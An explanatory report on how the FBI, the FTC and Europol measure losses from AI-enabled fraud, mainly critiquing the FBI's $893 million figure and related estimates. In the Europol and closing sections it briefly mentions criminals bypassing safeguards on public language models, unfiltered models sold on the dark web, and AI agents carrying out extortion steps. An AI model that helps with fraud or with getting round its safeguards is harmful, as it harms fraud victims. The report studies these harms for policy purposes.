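# Law Enforcement Data on Losses from AI-Enabled Fraud: the FBI, the FTC and Europol

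## How the FBI, the FTC and Europol record fraud

AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which the offender uses artificial intelligence, for example to write a plausible email, clone a relative's voice or fabricate a video of a celebrity recommending an investment. Three public bodies publish the most cited figures and assessments of the harm it does. In the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects reports of internet crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, keeps their reports in a database called Consumer Sentinel. Europol, the European Union's police agency, regularly publishes a report on cybercrime, the Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA).

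In April 2026 the FBI reported about $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025. This was the first time in the 25-year history of its annual report that it had counted AI-related complaints separately, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* (2026). It helps to separate three easily confused quantities before using that figure or any larger one.

An AI-related loss is a loss in a complaint that carries IC3's "AI Related" tag. The tag means only that the information reported refers to artificial intelligence. AI-enabled fraud is any fraud in which the offender used AI, whether or not the victim knew. An AI-attributable loss is money that the victim would have kept if the offender had not had AI.

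Suppose a man loses $50,000 to a fake trading site whose operators used a chatbot to write to him. He thinks the messages came from a human adviser and does not mention AI when he complains. The fraud is AI-enabled, but the loss is not recorded as AI-related. If the gang would have taken the same $50,000 with scripts written by its own staff, the AI-attributable loss is zero. If the chatbot kept him interested for an extra month and he sent $20,000 in that month, the AI-attributable loss is $20,000. Suppose instead that the site promised profits from a nonexistent "AI trading engine" and nobody used any AI. If he mentions the engine in his complaint, the whole $50,000 can be recorded as an AI-related loss.

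An agency can therefore total AI-related losses directly from complaints. It can identify AI-enabled fraud from them only where the victim correctly recognized that AI was used. It cannot determine AI-attributable losses from complaints, because those losses depend on what would have happened without AI.

### From a complaint to a statistic at IC3

IC3 has taken complaints since May 2000 and now receives almost 3,000 a day. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the process in April 2025. The online form asks for the complainant's name and contact details, any financial loss, the payment method and the recipient of the money. It also has an open text box for other details. The form does not ask complainants to pick a type of crime. FBI officials told GAO that it used to, but that complainants mostly picked the wrong type, which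 could send a complaint to the wrong investigators.

IC3's analysts therefore classify complaints based on what the victim wrote. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, they review complaints "as appropriate", so some may go unreviewed. Each complaint can have only one crime type, so a romance scam that ends in a fake investment has to be classified as either romance fraud or investment fraud.

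The analyst also applies an adjusted loss, the dollar amount that enters the totals. IC3 converts foreign currencies where it can and removes duplicate losses as far as possible, since some people file more than once. Losses also need adjusting because many complainants may overstate them to get faster attention, FBI officials told GAO, and others mistype them. The adjusted loss still doesn't cover all the harm. For ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer system until the owner pays, it leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of repairs, and some victims give no figure. These omissions are why the FBI reports only $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025.

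Once a complaint has a crime type, IC3 can add descriptors, which are tags for the medium or tool used in the crime. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* had one descriptor, for cryptocurrency. The 2025 edition has three: cryptocurrency, crimes against children and AI Related. The $11.4 billion in cryptocurrency losses for 2025 is already included in the totals for investment fraud, tech support fraud and other crime types, so adding it to those totals would count the same money twice. The same is true of AI-related losses.

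The published crime types do not account for every complaint. The 26 types for 2025 add up to about 768,000 complaints and $20.3 billion in losses, while the overall totals are just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion. Roughly 240,000 complaints therefore appear under no published type, and the FBI does not explain the gap in its notes on the data. If these complaints have no crime type, they cannot have a descriptor either. The gap is only about 3 percent of all losses, so it affects complaint counts more than dollar totals.

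IC3 runs this system mainly for investigators. According to an FBI leaflet for the public, IC3 groups related complaints into referrals for police and can alert banks quickly enough to freeze a victim's money. The annual statistics are a by-product, and the FBI warns that they describe one point in time and may change as cases develop.

### The IC3 totals for 2024 and 2025

The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints in 2024. About 30 percent of those complaints (256,256) reported an actual loss. The FBI calculates its average loss of $19,372 across all complaints, but the average among those that reported a loss was about $65,000.

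Losses reported to the FBI's IC3 rose 26 percent in 2025 to $20.877 billion, and complaints rose 17 percent to 1,008,597. Not all of these complaints concern fraud, since IC3 also takes reports of stalking, threats, data breaches and malware. The FBI attributes $17.697 billion of the losses (85 percent) and 452,868 of the complaints (45 percent) to cyber-enabled fraud, meaning fraud committed over the internet or with other technology. In 2024, cyber-enabled fraud accounted for $13.7 billion, or 83 percent of the losses.

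The six largest crime types by loss in 2025 were these:

| Crime type | Loss in 2024 | Loss in 2025 | Complaints in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | 72,984 |
| Business email compromise | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion | 24,768 |
| Tech and customer support | $1.46 billion | $2.13 billion | 47,794 |
| Personal data breach | $1.45 billion | $1.31 billion | 67,456 |
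| Confidence and romance | $0.67 billion | $0.93 billion | 23,159 |
| Government impersonation | $0.41 billion | $0.80 billion | 32,424 |

In business email compromise, an offender hijacks or imitates business communications to redirect a payment. In phishing and spoofing, the most common type of complaint, offenders send unsolicited messages that appear to come from a real company to obtain personal or login details. The table omits this category because its 191,561 complaints involved only $216 million in losses.

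Investment fraud accounts for two of every five dollars lost. Most of that, $7.2 billion, is cryptocurrency investment fraud, in which the offender befriends the victim online, shows fake profits on a fake platform and then refuses withdrawals. The FBI attributes these schemes largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to converse with victims. The total for any kind of fraud, including AI-enabled fraud, depends heavily on how much cryptocurrency investment fraud it includes.

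### Consumer Sentinel

The FTC built Consumer Sentinel for law enforcement too, and more than 2,000 US law enforcers can search it. Unlike IC3, it gathers reports from many other organisations as well as from the public. Nearly 180 sources contribute reports, according to the FTC's March 2026 testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). These sources include IC3, the Postal Inspection Service, state attorneys general, Microsoft and Western Union.

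GAO counted only 46 data contributors a year earlier. Part of the difference may come from what each agency counts as a source. The FTC's examples include Apple, LinkedIn and Zelle, which only link to the FTC's own form, while GAO put more than 50 organisations that direct consumers to the FTC in a separate group. The FTC, the Better Business Bureau (a non-profit that handles complaints about companies) and the FBI together supplied over 75 percent of the fraud complaints in 2024.

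Someone who reports to the FTC directly chooses from a list of fraud schemes and other consumer problems. Separate fields record the loss, the payment method and how the offender made contact. For reports from other organizations, FTC staff match the contributor's categories to their own where they can, and the agency has begun to use machine learning to check the category against the victim's account. These reports can lack information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, has no separate field for the amount lost, so the FTC's totals leave out losses described in the bureau's complaints. GAO concluded that this could make the totals too low.

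Consumers submitted 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Investment scams accounted for more than $7.9 billion, about half of the total. Imposter scams, in which the offender poses as a business, an official or someone the victim knows, were the most common, with over a million reports and more than $3.5 billion in losses. For 2024, the FTC (2025) counted 2.6 million fraud reports and more than $12.5 billion in losses, including $5.7 billion from investment scams and $2.95 billion from imposter scams.

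Reported losses began rising well before these two years and have grown by nearly 430 percent since 2020. The FTC attributes this largely to a sharp increase in people who report losing $100,000 or more. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of reports hardly changed, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27 to 38 percent. More persuasive fraud, perhaps partly due to AI, would produce this pattern, but so would a shift towards cryptocurrency investment schemes, which take large sums from each victim with or without AI.

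The FTC's published summaries do not separate AI-enabled fraud from other fraud. The categories singled out in its 2024 data are imposter scams, online shopping, business and job opportunities, investments and internet services. These describe the story the offender told or what was on offer, not the tools used. The FTC can report that text messages were the most common method of contact in 2025 because its form asks about contact. GAO's list of the form's fields includes no question about AI, and the FTC gives no AI figure in its account of fraud trends for 2025.

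When the FTC discusses AI in its testimony, one of its concerns is companies that lie about AI products. In August 2025 it sued the firm Air AI over claims about business growth, earnings and refunds. A customer of such a firm might well mention "artificial intelligence" in a complaint, even though the alleged deception is in the sales pitch and doesn't require AI.

### Why nobody can add the two American totals

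Adding the FBI's $20.9 billion to the FTC's $15.9 billion would count some losses twice, because IC3 sends many of its complaints to Sentinel, where they also enter the FTC's figures. If both agencies recorded each loss at the same amount, the combined total would be between $20.9 billion, with complete overlap, and $36.8 billion, with none.

IC3 complaints and Sentinel reports overlap only partly. IC3 withholds from Sentinel complaints filed on behalf of a named business and complaints it refers to an FBI field office. FBI officials told GAO that sharing reports from businesses, such as those about ransomware and database intrusions, could damage trust in the bureau. Much of the $3 billion in business email compromise losses is presumably missing from Sentinel for the same reason. Sentinel also holds reports from sources unrelated to IC3, and these need not involve the internet.

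The FTC and the FBI also categorise fraud differently. The FTC groups business, government and romance imposters under one heading, while the FBI has separate crime types for government impersonation, tech support and romance, and gives no total for imposters. The FTC uses "scam" to mean any fraud. The FBI generally reserves the word for cases in which the victim authorised the payment or willingly handed over information, although it sometimes uses "scam" and "fraud" interchangeably.

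GAO asked the FBI and the FTC to estimate scams alone for 2023. The FBI estimated 589,355 complaints and $10.55 billion in losses. The FTC estimated over 280,000 reports and $7.8 billion, using three of its categories as a stand-in for scams where the victim sends the money. GAO declined to combine the estimates because the agencies use different methods and "different, incomplete and, in limited cases, duplicative data".

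GAO asked the agencies to agree on a definition and produce one national estimate. By March 2026 they had done neither, GAO's director for forensic audits told Congress (Bagdoyan 2026, *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*). The FBI had said that it did not want to divert law enforcement resources to estimates, and that agencies with a statistical or consumer protection mandate, such as the FTC, were better placed to lead. The FTC pointed to the estimates it already publishes, which allow for victims who never report, and objected that GAO's suggested definition did not fit its legal duties. The United States therefore has no agreed fraud total from which to calculate the share involving AI.

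### Europol's threat assessment

In the IOCTA, Europol's analysts assess which criminal threats are growing and how offenders work, for the people who set police priorities. Europol does not collect complaints from the public or add up losses. It released the latest edition on 28 April 2026 (Riehle, 2026, *IOCTA 2026*).

Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) explains its method in an appendix. The core material is criminal intelligence that EU member states and partner forces contribute from major investigations Europol supported in 2025. Specialists at Europol's European Cybercrime Centre add their own knowledge, along with internal and external reports and open sources. The analysts then examine a set of indicators: criminal networks and their processes, infrastructure, finances and effect on society. Europol describes the data as mainly qualitative.

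This gives Europol information that IC3 and Sentinel lack. An investigator who seizes a fraud gang's computers can find a chatbot that the victims never suspected was involved. But the investigations lean towards cases large enough, or spread over enough countries, to need Europol's help, so they cannot be scaled up to estimate a total for the EU.

Europol says fraud schemes are the fastest-growing area of organised crime, but it gives no growth rate, period or comparison with drugs or other criminal markets. The American totals are consistent with rapid growth, since the FBI's figure for cyber-enabled fraud rose by 29 percent in a year, but they cannot show whether fraud is growing faster than other organised crime. Europol's claim also covers all fraud, not only fraud that uses AI.

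Europol mostly describes how criminals use AI. Generative AI lets networks outside the EU tailor their stories to each victim and reach many EU citizens quickly. It helps offenders pose as bank helpdesks or police officers, and it makes business email compromise more realistic. Fraudsters also use it to write code and call-centre scripts, and voice chatbots increasingly screen potential victims before a human takes over. Sellers on the dark web offer language models without the filters of commercial products. Europol also cites industry intelligence that criminals often rely on public models whose safeguards they have bypassed.

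None of these statements comes with a case, a count or a sum of money. The one police operation that Europol describes in detail in its fraud chapter involved a "SIM farm", racks of devices holding some 40,000 SIM cards. Seven Latvian nationals ran it, and customers used it to create more than 49 million online accounts. Europol puts the damage at millions of euros and does not mention AI. It does give figures for a case involving AI-generated child sexual abuse material, with 273 suspects and 25 arrests in 2025. Europol may have comparable evidence on AI in fraud that it cannot publish, but readers cannot judge how often these techniques are used or how much money criminals make from them.

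Europol uses its strongest language in its forecasts. It expects agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, to automate parts of the criminal process and raise the threat from online fraud to "unprecedented levels". It also foresees an autonomous digital workforce replacing labour-intensive operations. Europol is not quite consistent about how much of this has already happened. It writes in the fraud chapter that agentic AI "remains a developing driver for crime", but in the closing outlook that offenders have already begun to use systems that can run entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement.

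Earlier editions do not provide a baseline. When the 2024 assessment came out, the German news agency dpa reported Europol's warning that AI-assisted cybercrime was increasingly starting to challenge the police. According to dpa, offenders were already making wide use of deepfakes and copying voices for phone calls to extort money or obtain bank details. The 2025 edition, *Steal, deal and repeat*, focused on the trade in stolen data. The 2026 subtitle includes AI, alongside encryption and proxies. Europol has given AI more prominence, but the editions have no consistent measure that would show how much AI-enabled fraud has grown.

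## The FBI's count of losses in complaints that mention AI

The FBI described how criminals use AI before it counted losses in complaints that mention AI. Its *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a public warning issued on 3 December, lists 17 uses of generative AI, grouped by the type of content the offender generates.

Offenders use generated text to create fictitious social media profiles in bulk, write to more people in less time, translate without the grammatical errors that can reveal a foreign writer, and fill fake investment sites with content. Some put chatbots on their sites to steer visitors towards malicious links. They generate images for profile photos, fake driver's licenses and police credentials, disaster pictures for bogus charities, and pornographic pictures of a victim for blackmail. They clone voices to pose as a relative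 in trouble or to get into someone's bank account. They use generated video to appear as a company executive or a police officer in a live call, or to convince a victim that an online friend is real.

According to the FBI, AI reduces the time and effort it takes to deceive each target and corrects human errors that might otherwise have served as a warning. The bureau gave no loss figure, count of complaints or named case. Correcting errors may also make such complaints hard to count, because a victim who might once have spotted a clumsy translation now sees ordinary English and has nothing to report about it. The FBI listed what victims should include in a complaint, such as payment details and how the contact began, but did not ask whether they suspected AI.

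### The 2025 figures

Sixteen months later, the FBI published its first count, which covered 22,364 complaints from 2025 with the AI Related descriptor and adjusted losses of $893,346,472. The FBI's definition of the descriptor is "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)."

AI-related complaints make up 2.2 percent of all complaints to IC3 in 2025 and 4.3 percent of losses. Their average loss is about $40,000, roughly double the average for all complaints, mainly because so many of them concern investment fraud. These are the five crime types with the largest AI-related losses:

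| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related loss | Share of all losses for the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

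Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-related losses. About 83 percent of the AI-related total also carries the cryptocurrency descriptor, so these losses come largely from the fake trading platforms that dominate IC3's losses overall. Investment complaints that mention AI average about $145,000, against $117,000 for those that do not. AI may help offenders take more from each victim, or people who have lost more may write longer complaints and so be more likely to mention AI. The FBI publishes no data that would distinguish between these explanations.

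Voice cloning accounts for very little of the AI-related total. Victims reported losing just over $5 million, about 0.6 percent of that total, to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in an emergency. The FBI does not say whether every one of these victims heard a cloned voice.

Some of the tagged complaints are not about fraud. They include 763 reports of harassment or stalking and 95 threats of violence, which involved little money. In intellectual property and counterfeiting, 63 complaints that mention AI account for $10.1 million, or 38 percent of all losses of that type. The FBI does not explain why the share is so high. A few artists or software owners accusing an AI company of copying their work could account for it, and their complaints would meet the definition even though no fraudster had used AI.

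The breakdown by crime type also falls short of the headline totals. Its 26 types add up to 13,496 AI-related complaints and $798.6 million in losses, a shortfall of 8,868 complaints and $94.8 million. The totals should match, because IC3 adds descriptors only to complaints that already have a crime type. The report also gives two different counts of complaints with both the AI and cryptocurrency descriptors. Its AI section gives 7,623 complaints and $658.7 million, while its cryptocurrency section gives 8,712 complaints and $741.6 million. The FBI may have compiled the tables at different times or from different sets of complaints.

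The dollar discrepancy is modest. If the smaller total were correct, AI-related losses would be 3.8 percent of all losses instead of 4.3 percent. But nearly 40 percent of the AI-related complaints have no published crime type, so the complaint counts in the table could be much too low.

### AI that victims do not notice

IC3 can tag only what a complainant reports. In investment fraud, complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. The FBI describes this difference as "demonstrating that many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved".

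The figures alone do not demonstrate that, because they would be the same if offenders had used no AI in the other $8 billion of fraud. The FBI's conclusion depends on a separate belief that AI is common in investment fraud, which it supports with descriptions of methods but no measurements. Under the heading "How AI Could Be Used in Frauds/Scams", it says that scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target, and that investment clubs use AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives.

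There are still good reasons to think that victims often fail to notice AI. Someone reading chat messages usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote them. In 2025 the FBI's Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 percent did not know they were being defrauded. People who believe in the investment have little reason to wonder whether a program is writing to them, though some may reconsider once they learn of the fraud. Checking the offer does not always help either, because scammers back up deepfake endorsements with spoof websites, invented news articles and fake reviews, so that a quick search appears to confirm it, as Australia's financial regulator, ASIC (2026), has warned.

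People under 18 also mention AI more often than people aged 60 or over, in 2.7 percent of complaints compared with 1.6 percent. This may be because the two groups report different crimes. But if older victims are less likely to suspect AI, IC3 is missing some uses of AI in the age group that reports the largest losses, $7.7 billion in 2025.

### Scams that advertise AI

IC3 can also tag a complaint about a fraud that used AI only as a selling point. Fake trading tools are the clearest examples. In January 2024 the CFTC, the US regulator of futures and other derivatives, warned that fraudsters were using public interest in AI to sell trading bots and "signals", sometimes with a promised success rate of 100 percent. It had alleged several such frauds in recent years, most of which had cost customers tens of millions of dollars each. In the largest, the operator of Mirror Trading International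 promised at least 10 percent a month from a trading bot and took more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people over about three years. That is nearly twice the FBI's whole AI-related total for 2025. The operator did very little trading and paid earlier investors with money from later ones.

Because ASIC arranges the removal of scam websites, it sees pitches that no victim has complained about. ASIC (2025) listed "AI washing", meaning false claims that a trading bot uses AI, among the top five trends from six months of this work. The regulator had 11,964 phishing and investment scam sites removed in 2025, but it does not say how many of them advertised AI.

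Some frauds both use AI and advertise it. ASIC (2026) published the text of a video advertisement for an AI trading system called "Deep Blue", which had supposedly turned $500 into $1,247 between a Monday and a Thursday. ASIC suspects that scammers used AI to make such videos, and says that the trading bots they promote are very unlikely to exist. A victim who complained about "the AI" would probably mean the bot. IC3 could tag the complaint as AI-related, and AI would have played a part, but in making the video rather than in the bot.

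A case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed in December 2025, over $14 million taken through "investment clubs" on WhatsApp, shows how hard it can be to separate the two. According to The Record, many of the advertisements for the clubs used deepfake videos of well-known financial professionals. The Hacker News (2025) reported that inside the clubs, a fake "professor" and "assistant" sent recommendations that they falsely claimed came from AI-generated signals. The Record described the same recommendations simply as "AI-generated investment tips". A victim filling in a form can lose that distinction too, as the journalist did when summarizing a legal complaint. Two of the defendants were called AI Wealth and AI Investment Education Foundation, so a victim could mention AI just by naming the company.

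The FTC's cases mostly involve business opportunities. The agency alleges that Ascend Ecom defrauded consumers of at least $25 million by promising that "cutting edge" AI tools would help them earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops. In its complaint against Air AI, the FTC alleges that the company had taken roughly $19 million since early 2023. Air AI accepted a ban on marketing business opportunities in March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes another order with a judgment of more than $15.7 million and an action against Click Profit, which claimed that an "AI supercomputer" powered its customers' online shops.

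The three sums come to about $60 million over several years, much less than the $893 million in one year. But lawsuits are a poor guide to how common these scams are. The FTC told Congress that cases against foreign businesses are difficult and expensive, and many of the fake trading platforms operate from abroad. It also said that deceptive claims about AI had "become more prevalent", without giving a number. The highlights of *Enforcement Statistics* (2026), from NASAA, the association of state and other North American securities regulators, list 677 new investigations involving digital assets in 2025 and 181 involving social media fraud, but have no category for AI.

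In the FBI's breakdown, complaints that mention AI account for 7.3 percent of investment fraud losses, but only about 1.4 percent of other losses with a published crime type. False advertising could explain much of the difference, because fake trading bots count as investment fraud, whereas someone pretending to be a supplier or a lover has no reason to advertise AI. Deepfake celebrity endorsements could also explain it, since they are most useful for selling investments and are easier to notice than generated text. The FBI could find out by reading a random sample of the 4,356 investment complaints and recording whether each victim described a tool the offender used or a product the offender claimed to sell.

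That sample would also show how many victims were guessing. A complainant may decide that a caller with an odd voice was a machine, or that messages in very good English came from a chatbot. IC3 can tag either complaint as AI-related even if neither the complainant nor the analyst can check whether AI was used.

### Is $893 million a floor?

Accounts of the figure tend to omit the word "reference". In its own announcement, as it appears in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026), the FBI wrote that artificial intelligence "accounts for" the 22,364 complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* (2026) called the $632 million in investment losses "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, which goes well beyond the FBI's definition. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) described the total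 as "a floor, not a ceiling", on the grounds that it includes only the AI that victims recognized.

That argument allows for only one kind of error. Calculating the losses from AI-enabled fraud in IC3's complaints would require subtracting from the FBI's $893 million any tagged losses in which no offender used AI, and adding any untagged losses in which one did. The FBI's figure is a floor only if the additions are at least as large as the subtractions.

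The FBI's count of $893 million probably understates losses from AI-enabled fraud. Complaints that do not mention AI account for about $20 billion in losses. Even in the extreme case that none of the complaints that mention AI actually involved it, AI use in 4.5 percent of the other losses, by value, would bring the total back to $893 million. If half of the losses in complaints that mention AI did not involve it, 2.2 percent would be enough. Such rates seem plausible given the range of uses that the FBI and Europol describe, but the FBI's count contains no evidence about AI use in complaints that do not mention it. The same uncertainty affects larger figures built on the FBI's data, such as the Consumer Federation of America's $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

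For AI-attributable losses, $893 million is not a floor in any sense, because offenders might have taken nearly all of the money without AI.

The count cannot show growth either, because IC3 did not use the AI Related descriptor in 2023 or 2024. The 2026 figures will allow a first comparison, but a rise would be hard to interpret. As more people hear about AI scams, more will mention AI in their complaints, even if offenders use it no more than before.

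## Estimating how much fraud is due to AI

The AI-attributable loss, meaning the money victims would have kept if offenders had no AI, is the product of three numbers:

AI-attributable loss = true fraud losses × share of those losses in which offenders used AI × part of that share that AI added

The man who lost $50,000 to a fake trading site lost $20,000 of it because a chatbot kept him interested for an extra month, so the last factor, the share of the loss due to AI, is 40 percent in his case.

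All three factors need to be measured in dollars, because a few large losses make up most of the total. According to the FTC's December report on older consumers (2025), 13 percent of the people who reported losing money to fraud in 2024 lost $10,000 or more, and they accounted for 93 percent of the money lost. Most of the available evidence consists of counts of victims or messages rather than dollar amounts.

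### True losses

Consumers reported losing about $12.8 billion in 2024. The FTC estimates that the true figure was between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion. It divides reported losses by the fraction of victims who report, which it takes from a 2020 study by the economist Devesh Raval. He matched customer records from nine FTC cases against complaints in Consumer Sentinel, and found that 2 percent of victims had complained where the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7 percent where it was higher.

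For the upper estimate, the FTC applies those two rates to everyone. This raises reported losses under $1,000 from $154 million to $7.7 billion, and reported losses of $1,000 or more from $12.6 billion to about $188 billion. For the lower estimate, it assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more filed a report, so it leaves the $11.8 billion in that bracket unadjusted. That assumption accounts for the entire $165 billion gap between the two estimates. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss as high as $10,000. The FTC calls the lower figure "very conservative", but it gave only the upper one in its March 2026 testimony to Congress.

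An even lower reporting rate often appears in this debate. In a 2021 analysis of FTC surveys, K. B. Anderson found that 4.8 percent of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Dividing $12.8 billion by 4.8 percent would give $267 billion. The FTC does not do this, and it would be a mistake, because the frauds in those surveys were mostly small, and people who lose a little have much less reason to report it than people who lose a lot. In the 2017 survey, the median loss was $100 and three-quarters of victims lost $250 or less.

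Surveys can avoid the problem by asking people directly. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), conducted with the Stop Scams Alliance, surveyed 5,173 American adults about 2025. Banks, telecoms firms and technology companies including Meta paid for the survey. About 5.8 percent of respondents said they had personally lost money to a scam, and their average loss was $4,371. Across 267 million adults, that amounts to $68 billion in losses, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion.

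The interval is wide because the average depends on a handful of people with large losses. The median loss was only $500. If 50,000 Americans lose $100,000 or more in a year, a sample of this size would contain one of them on average. The estimate would be too low if the sample contained none and too high if it contained three. Gallup also asked only about the costliest scam in each household and left out businesses, so business email compromise is largely missing.

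Gallup found that victims reported 13 percent of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, but the rate rose with the amount lost, from 3 percent of scams under $125 to 20 percent of those costing $2,000 or more. This helps to reconcile the estimates. The FTC assumed that Sentinel receives either 6.7 or 100 percent of losses of $10,000 or more. Using 20 percent instead gives about $79 billion for 2024, well within Gallup's interval. The check is rough, because only 59 people in the survey had reported to a federal body and Sentinel also gets complaints from other sources, but it suggests that the true figure is well below $195.9 billion.

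The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates in *The Scam Economy* (2026) that losses were $148.2 billion in 2025. It multiplies IC3's total by 7.1 because about 14 percent of fraud victims report to law enforcement, according to a 2017 survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics. "Law enforcement" includes the local police, so fewer than 14 percent of victims may report to IC3, which would make the multiplier too small. But 14 percent is a share of victims, and if people with large losses report more often, IC3's total already includes more than 14 percent of the dollars lost, which would make the multiplier too large. IC3's total also includes crimes other than fraud. Restricting the calculation to cyber-enabled fraud lowers the estimate to $125.6 billion.

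### The share of fraud that uses AI

The group multiplies the FBI's $893 million by the same 7.1 to get its much-repeated estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Because it also multiplies the total by 7.1, the AI share stays at 4.3 percent, and the calculation adds no evidence about how often criminals use AI. The estimate also carries over every error in the FBI's tag, and it works only if victims who would mention AI are as likely to report as other victims. In its July 2026 press release, the group says AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but its $148.2 billion total already includes that money.

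The best recent survey evidence comes from Gallup, which asked 472 people in households that had lost money to a scam, "Did the scam include any of the following?" Twelve percent said yes to AI or a deepfake, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Gallup notes that respondents had to judge for themselves and that AI can be hard to detect. Some may also have meant an AI product that the scammer advertised. The press has nonetheless reported the result as 12 percent of scams using AI.

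Even so, 12 percent is more than five times the 2.2 percent of IC3 complaints that mention AI. One likely reason is that Gallup asked about AI, whereas people filing complaints with IC3 have to bring it up themselves. The two groups also differ, since IC3 takes reports of threats and data breaches as well as scams.

Gallup's result is a share of scams, and half of those scams cost $500 or less, so we can infer little from it about the large losses that make up most of the total. In IC3's data, complaints that mention AI make up about twice as large a share of losses as of complaints. If the same were true of Gallup's scams, those involving AI would account for about a quarter of the money lost, but nobody has published a breakdown of those losses by AI involvement.

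Researchers can also look for AI in the messages themselves, which does not depend on what victims notice. In 2025, a team from Columbia University and the email security firm Barracuda used software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. They estimated that AI wrote 14 percent of business email compromise messages and 51 percent of spam in April 2025. Complaints that mention AI account for only $30 million, or 1 percent, of the $3.05 billion in business email compromise losses reported to IC3 in 2025. If AI-written messages succeeded as often as the rest and brought in similar sums, they would account for about $430 million of those losses.

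That is good evidence that victims miss most of the AI in this type of fraud, but it doesn't apply to other types. Classifiers of this kind make mistakes, and they can't distinguish a fraudster who asked a chatbot for the whole scheme from one who had it correct the spelling. Email filters also don't cover the weeks of private chat that precede fake cryptocurrency investment, which accounts for most of the losses.

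### How much AI adds

If AI multiplies the amount a fraud takes by *m*, the share of the loss that AI added is 1 − 1/*m*. If AI doubles the amount, it accounts for half of the loss, and if it raises the amount by a third, it accounts for a quarter. If AI doesn't change the amount, its share is zero, however many criminals use it.

The most relevant experiment concerns romance baiting, in which the offender builds up an online relationship before proposing an investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted for seven days with a human partner and with a language model, both following the same instructions. They trusted the language model more. When the partner then made a request, 46 percent complied with the model's and 18 percent with the human's. If these rates are taken at face value, *m* is about 2.6, and AI would account for 61 percent of the takings.

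Taking the experiment's result at face value would be rash. Doing what a new acquaintance asks during a study is very different from transferring one's savings, and a practised scammer may be more persuasive than the human partners were. But the experiment does make it hard to argue that chatbots are too stilted to gain anyone's trust over a week.

Results for email suggest a smaller effect on each message. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of research on attacks and defences, describes a 2024 study of phishing emails sent within an organization, in which emails from a language model worked as well as those written by communications professionals. Compared with those professionals, *m* is 1 and AI adds nothing. But few fraudsters write that well, and those who write badly have the most to gain. With AI, a fraudster can also send many more messages for the same money. If the success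 rate stays the same and the number of targets triples, victims lose up to three times as much, and an experiment that compares one message with another will not show this increase.

The largest published estimate of AI's effect on fraud is based on cryptocurrency payments. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) includes an estimate that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud. INTERPOL (2026) left out the word "estimated" in its press release. The assessment's only source for the number is a January 2026 blog post by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency transactions and sells the results to governments and businesses.

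*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), given to a Senate committee by Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence, reports the company's comparison of scams that had sent cryptocurrency to Chinese vendors of AI tools, such as face-swapping software, with scams that had no such link. Scams linked to the vendors took in an average of $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for the others. These figures are revenues, and Chainalysis did not measure costs, so the comparison does not establish anything about profit.

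The 4.5 figure also does not show that AI caused the difference. Large, well-run gangs are more likely to buy every kind of tool, and they would take more money than small ones anyway. Other figures in the testimony show how strong this effect can be. Burns Koven also reports that scams using phishing kits are 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and that those buying social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. Buying a phishing kit is very unlikely to multiply a small-time scammer's income by 688, and the 4.5 deserves the same caution because it comes from the same kind of comparison.

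There is also an error in the other direction, which would make the comparison understate the difference between using AI and not using it. Many scammers pay for AI by ordinary means, as Burns Koven acknowledges, so the group without a visible link must include some AI users.

The daily figures are more informative about how AI might help. Scams linked to AI vendors had a median revenue of $4,838 a day, against $518 for other scams, and received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89. Both ratios are about nine to one. Although one compares medians and the other averages, they suggest that these operations collect more payments, not bigger ones. Chainalysis thinks that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once, which would fit these figures, but having more staff could also explain them.

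INTERPOL also claims that AI agents can now plan and carry out entire fraud schemes. The steps it lists include breaking into systems, choosing valuable data and calculating a ransom, and it cites as an example an August 2025 threat report by the AI company Anthropic. These are steps in extortion after a computer intrusion, so they can't be used to estimate how much more an investment or romance scam earns when AI runs the conversation.

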